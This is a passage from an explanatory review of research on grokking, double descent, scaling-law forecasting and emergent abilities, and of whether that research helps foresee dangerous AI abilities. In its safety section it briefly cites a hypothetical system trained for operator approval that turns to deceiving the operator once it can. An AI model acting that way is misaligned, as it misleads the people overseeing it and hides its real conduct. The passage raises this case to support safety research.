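Song and Ye (2026) ran a more direct test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, using modular division, the same task as Davies and colleagues. For each network size, they measured how many epochs the network took to generalise and how many it took to memorise an equal amount of randomly labelled data, which has no rule to find.

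The times needed to memorise and to generalise both fall as networks grow, but memorising speeds up far more. According to the fitted formulas, doubling a network so that the data take up a quarter of its storage capacity instead of half makes memorising about 48 times faster and generalising only about twice as fast. The outcome therefore depends on the network's size. The smallest networks neither memorise nor generalise within the time allowed. Medium-sized ones generalise without delay, even when they have ample capacity to memorise. Larger ones memorise first and generalise later, which is grokking.

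In a 2017 forerunner of this result, Krueger, Devansh Arpit and others compared how networks fit real and noisy data. They found that extra capacity speeds up the fitting of noisy data more than the fitting of real data, and that networks do not yet learn the noise early in training.

Pope was right that larger networks learn faster, but they don't speed up evenly, and this unevenness produces the delay. It also limits Claim 2. Song and Ye's curves show networks that have memorised but not yet generalised only if training stops before the point where the two times are equal. With longer training, test accuracy simply rises with size and model-wise grokking disappears.

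Their formulas can also predict where grokking should stop. The researchers fitted the formulas to division modulo ten primes between 97 and 139, and calculated that no size of network would grok consistently for moduli above about 168. Five networks did so at 173, 181 and 191, but none of those they tried did at 193, 197 or 199. The prediction was roughly right, though the formulas need new constants for each training setup.

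### Two speeds inside one network

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) looked for fast and slow processes inside the network. They split the network into an encoder, which turns each input into an internal representation, and a readout, the final layer, which turns that representation into an answer. To judge the encoder, they randomly projected its representations into fewer and fewer dimensions and recorded the critical dimension, the smallest number of dimensions that kept the classes separable. A lower critical dimension means a better organised representation.

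They applied this to three tasks: modular addition, combining permutations of five objects, and finding which three of 40 bits determine an answer. An influential earlier account by Kumar and colleagues held that a network groks when it switches from nearly fixed internal features to learning new ones. On a strict reading of that account, the critical dimension should stay level during the long plateau and then drop, but it fell gradually throughout training. Between 5% and 50% of its total fall on test data came before test accuracy began to rise.

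Meanwhile the readout was adapting to the training examples. Chou and colleagues measured separately how well the representation grouped training and test inputs by their correct labels. The gap between the two was typically widest after the network had fitted its training data but before it began to generalise, and it closed as grokking finished. The gap was much smaller in similar networks that they set up not to grok.

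This is good support for Claim 1 in the case of grokking, where a slow process that generalises eventually overtakes a fast one that does not. The results for double descent are harder to reconcile with the claim. Chou and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs, some of them deliberately mislabelled. The encoder's representations got worse while test accuracy was falling. When accuracy recovered, the wrong labels influenced the readout's updates more than the right ones did. Double descent did not occur without mislabelled images.

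Claim 1 requires a slow pattern that generalises well and drives the recovery, but these measurements show no clear sign of one. They do not test Claim 2, because Chou and colleagues did not vary the size of their networks.

Even two grokking curves may have different causes. Chou and colleagues re-examined a case from *Omnigrok*, in which a network with unusually large starting parameters learned to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 examples. The network's representations deteriorated before it began to generalise, and it ended at about 80% accuracy, while a much older method gets close to 98% on the same task. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) makes the general point that "similar learning curves can conceal different reasons" for a delay. This is a problem for Claim 1, which argues partly from the resemblance between two curves.

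*Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* found behaviour closer to a slowly learned pattern that generalises. Its largest network learned the correctly labelled images first, and test loss rose as it then learned the mislabelled ones. After about 7,000 epochs, test loss began to fall again, although the network still fitted the wrong labels. By then the network was processing mislabelled images differently from correctly labelled ones, especially in its deeper layers, and the test images it classified correctly resembled the correctly labelled group.

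The paper argues that differences in learning speed cannot explain such good results from a network that has also fitted the noise. The 2022 model can reproduce these results. In the last row of the table above, test accuracy is 0.86 even though the overfitting pattern is still at full strength. But the model gets this result by assuming a preference for the slow pattern. Circuit efficiency may explain that preference in modular arithmetic, but nobody has shown that it does so for mislabelled photographs.

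## Whether this research helps to foresee dangerous abilities

Both groups gave safety as a reason for their work. Caballero and colleagues hope that better forecasts will warn of new abilities, such as reasoning, and new behaviours, such as deception, and so "help avoid unpleasant surprises". Davies and colleagues start from the harder problem that developers may need to be certain a model is safe before they scale it up beyond their control. Testing the larger model would then come too late, so developers would need a theory of what scaling does.

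One of their examples is a system trained to win its operator's short-term approval. While the system is weak, good work may be its only way to get approval. Once it can deceive the operator, deception may win more approval than good work. The example also shows a limit of curve fitting. The approval score could keep rising smoothly through the change, so even a perfect forecast of that score would give no warning. A forecaster would need a separate measure of deception. Caballero and colleagues extrapolated many quantities, including the helpfulness of a language model trained on human feedback, but not deception.

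The safety argument needs three premises:

1. Dangerous abilities or behaviours can change abruptly as scale increases.
2. Measurements at smaller scales can reveal such changes in advance.
3. The knowledge helps safety more than it speeds up the development of more capable AI.

### Do abilities appear abruptly?

According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), the most widely used definition of an emergent ability comes from Jason Wei and colleagues. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if it appears abruptly and nobody would have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. Caballero and colleagues use a much broader definition, which counts any curve with at least one break as emergent. This includes nearly every plot in their paper. It also includes the metals networks described earlier, whose error merely fell faster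 beyond a certain amount of data, and even curves that get worse after the break.

Under the wide definition, emergence is a matter of degree. Breaks differ in size and sharpness, and the paper treats large, sharp ones as the extreme cases. One advantage of this definition is that it allows emergent abilities to be forecast. On Wei's definition they never can be, because a successful forecast shows that the ability wasn't emergent. But the wide definition also makes the first premise almost trivially true, while a safety argument needs large, sharp breaks in abilities that matter.

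Some published jumps are large. Berti and colleagues cite results on three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many such jumps come from how answers are scored. For example, if a five-digit answer counts as correct only when all five digits are right, a steady rise in the chance of getting each digit right, from 50% to 70% to 90%, raises the chance of a correct answer from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models seemed to improve smoothly.

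Berti and colleagues are not persuaded by Schaeffer's argument. A model that adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724 is wrong by 7,000 but loses very little under partial credit. They also point to tasks, including translation from French to English, on which the jump appears even with a graded score. For safety, an all-or-nothing score is sometimes the right one, because a program for breaking into a computer either works or doesn't. Schaeffer's point is still useful to forecasters, since a graded score may start to improve while accuracy remains near zero.

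In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) proposed that the jumps are real but partly a matter of luck. They compared copies of the same network trained from different random starting points. On some tasks the copies fell into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed, and the share that succeeded grew gradually with scale. If that share were 10%, 50% and 90% at three sizes, someone who trained one network of each size might well see two failures and then a success, and report a sudden new ability. The average over many runs would rise steadily. The two groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so they were not a product of the accuracy metric.

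Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a network when an ability appears suddenly. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some smaller models never did. Each successful run learned the task abruptly, at a point in training that varied widely between runs but came earlier on average in larger models.

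The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier parts of a text. The relevant parts of the network spread their attention almost evenly before the jump and focused it on the few earlier items that mattered afterwards. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, it recovered most of the later performance. The choice of score could not have produced this result, so it is good evidence that some jumps are real.

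Other evidence points towards gradual change. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks in two sets of models from a public leaderboard (1,186 and 4,569 models). However, pooling so many different models would blur jumps that came at different model sizes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), published in October, still reports disagreement about whether emergence is sudden. A modest version of the first premise is safe, since individual networks do acquire some abilities abruptly. The clearest cases are copying and arithmetic, and expecting the same of deception requires a further inference.

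### How close to the break must the measurements come?

Caballero and colleagues tested the limits of their formula on four-digit addition. They trained one-layer transformers on 144 to 1,008 sums and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. The curve has a sharp break at about 415 examples, after which performance improves much faster. To forecast the rest of the curve accurately, they needed measurements from datasets of at least 720 examples, well past the break. Their largest dataset was only 1.4 times that size, so they predicted only how an improvement already under way would continue.

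Noise was only part of the problem, because the forecast also failed on noise-free points until they reached about 415. These artificial points were generated from the fitted formula, as if infinitely many runs had been averaged.

The earlier worked curve, which breaks at x = 1,000, shows why. The table compares the effects of a sharp and a smooth version of that break at x = 100, a tenth of the way there. The last row gives the number of runs that must be averaged to make the uncertainty no larger than the effect, assuming single runs vary by 10%.

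| At x = 100 | Sharp break (f1 = 0.2) | Smooth break (f1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the coming break on y | 0.00008% | 3.7% |
| Steepness of the curve (0.1 with no break) | 0.100004 | 0.136 |
| Runs needed to match the effect | About 16 billion | About 7 |

The smooth break has already made the curve noticeably steeper, while the sharp one has had almost no visible effect. A real forecast of the smooth break would need many more than seven runs, because the forecaster has six constants to estimate. In theory, any stretch of a noise-free curve of this kind determines the rest. The simulation therefore presumably failed below 415 because of the limits of numerical curve fitting, but a forecaster with noisy real data is in an even worse position.

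A reader on an online forum objected that the formula works well within a given stretch of a curve but can't be used to predict when the next break will come. Caballero replied that it can if the break is smooth enough and the forecaster has a very large number of runs, but not if the break is sharp. His answer agrees with the table. However, the safety argument depends mostly on predicting sharp breaks, since those are the ones that would take developers by surprise. The paper also states that if a sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest measurement, there is currently no way to extrapolate past it.

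A developer can train thousands of tiny networks but will usually train its largest model only once. If runs divide into successes and failures, as Zhao and colleagues found, even a perfect forecast of the average result across runs gives only the odds that the large model will have a dangerous ability.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, the extension by Caballero and colleagues to several inputs, has the same limit, but there may be a partial way around it. With two inputs, the measurements need only come close to some point on the line where the break occurs. If an ability appears either in a large network after short training or in a small one after long training, low-compute runs of the small network might reveal where the line is. The paper demonstrated the limit on an artificial puzzle, so this workaround is still speculative.

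Other researchers look for a signal that changes before the break, and Berti and colleagues describe two such attempts in their survey. Shengding Hu and colleagues had models try each task many times, which can reveal success rates too small for ordinary tests to detect, but they tested only models with up to 2.4 billion parameters. Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models directly on the task, which makes the jump occur at a smaller scale, and used this shift to make predictions about ordinary models up to about four times larger. Berti and colleagues also note that OpenAI reported in 2023 that it could anticipate GPT-4's performance using less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, but that it did not disclose its method and some abilities remained unpredictable.

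### How many tests follow a predictable trend?

Four-digit addition may not be an unusually bad case. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 downstream tasks from an earlier study of language models, which expected performance to be a simple function of training loss. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern or had no trend.

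The trends also depended on details of the experimental setup. Researchers often compare training datasets by plotting task performance against loss on some reference text. When Lourie and colleagues changed the reference text from web pages to computer code, the dataset that had looked better for one question-answering task looked worse. They also compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one team's models improved steadily, while the trend for the other team's models changed direction. The teams had trained on some of the same data, but their experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

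This work did not test the broken power law, which can represent some of the curves that the simpler formula could not. The broken power law is still of little help when a task shows no trend or when the noise is larger than the effect. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may eventually make such forecasts routine. For now, anyone forecasting a dangerous ability would first have to show that their test of it scales predictably in the setting where they plan to use it.

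### Does grokking matter outside the laboratory?

Davies and colleagues wanted a theory of learning more than a forecast, so the case for their work depends on whether studying grokking and double descent helps explain the networks that people deploy. Quintin Pope doubted that it does. He pointed out in 2023 that better training settings can remove grokking, and concluded that it is probably a by-product of moderately bad settings. The developers of a very advanced AI would presumably use good settings, so the results may not apply to their systems. Jeffares and van der Schaar similarly class both phenomena as edge cases and see little value in explaining them for their own sake.

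They do defend studying them as tests of broader theories, because an extreme case can refute a general account of learning that ordinary training would never challenge. Grokking suggests that a network can improve steadily inside while its accuracy stays flat, which has led researchers to look for better measures of progress. Chou and colleagues, for example, tracked the critical dimension, which began to fall before test accuracy rose. Such measures are the most promising connection between grokking research and foresight, because one that changes early could give researchers warning of a sharp break that they would not get from performance alone.

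In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, a practical language model with 7 billion parameters. Across ten saved versions of the model, they found no point at which it grokked as a whole. But when they matched groups of training texts with similar test questions, accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for material that the model learned later.

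The evidence is weaker than it looks from the curves. Li and colleagues grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so each group's curve was bound to jump at that point. The delay is more informative, but it isn't clear that it came after memorisation. OLMoE was trained on its data only about once, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that repetition cannot explain a low loss on text the model has not yet been trained on.

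They also propose an internal measure. OLMoE sends each input through a changing selection of smaller networks, called experts, and different texts followed increasingly similar routes as training went on. Berti and colleagues report that measures of this change correlated with test accuracy at more than 0.97. But the comparison used only ten versions of a model that was improving anyway, so many steadily changing quantities would correlate nearly as strongly. A useful warning would also have to come before the improvement, which a high correlation at the same moment does not establish.

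### Who gains from better forecasts?

Both groups of researchers worried that their work might do harm. Davies and colleagues write that a science of deep learning might hasten dangerous abilities, which they call "a major drawback of this line of research". They tentatively defend the work by arguing that developers can probably build human-level AI without understanding deep learning much better than they do now, but that building it safely is harder and will probably require a more robust theory. If so, theory contributes more to safety than to capabilities. They add that this argument "is speculative, and may turn out to be wrong".

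Models have become far more capable since 2022 while emergent abilities, as Berti and colleagues put it, "remain poorly understood", which fits the first half of that defence. But this doesn't show that better theory would do little to speed up progress. Jeffares and van der Schaar credit research on these phenomena with practical benefits that include a better way to set learning rates layer by layer and a numerically more stable version of a standard network component. Both improve training, and anyone who wants a stronger model can use them.

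Caballero and colleagues raise the same worry about their formula and give two replies. The first is that safety researchers can also use it to predict how their own methods will scale. The second is that older scaling laws are especially bad at predicting downstream performance, including on safety tests where the performance of future systems might change direction, so a formula that can follow such changes should help safety in particular. That reply would be strong if the formula forecast downstream performance reliably. But someone watching for a dangerous ability needs to know when it will arrive, which is more than a developer needs to know to choose the training method that will do better at scale, the use that the 2022 paper puts first.

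*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on the same data have much the same abilities if their training loss is the same. A developer who wants a better model can therefore concentrate on lowering loss, which scaling laws predict comparatively well, and the abilities will follow. Predicting which abilities will follow remains unreliable. On present evidence, scaling laws are more useful for building capable models than for foreseeing what those models will be able to do. This counts against the third premise, at least for curve fitting.

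Caballero and colleagues warn that accurate forecasts may take many expensive measurements, so large technology companies, which have more computing power, may have more foresight than universities, and the gap may widen. The 2026 results on small models are mildly encouraging because scaling laws for loss held in models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on a single graphics processor. Finding the law still required an extensive search, since the estimate was unreliable with 16 combinations of training settings at each model size but accurate with 256.

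Those laws predicted loss well in models up to about ten times larger than the ones used for fitting. For still larger models, estimates from separate samples of 128 runs at each size diverged, because small errors grow as the laws are extrapolated further. A university group can therefore study how loss scales in small models at modest cost. To forecast a sharp change in a frontier model, it would still need measurements from near that change. If the change occurs at frontier scale, only the largest developers can afford to make those measurements.
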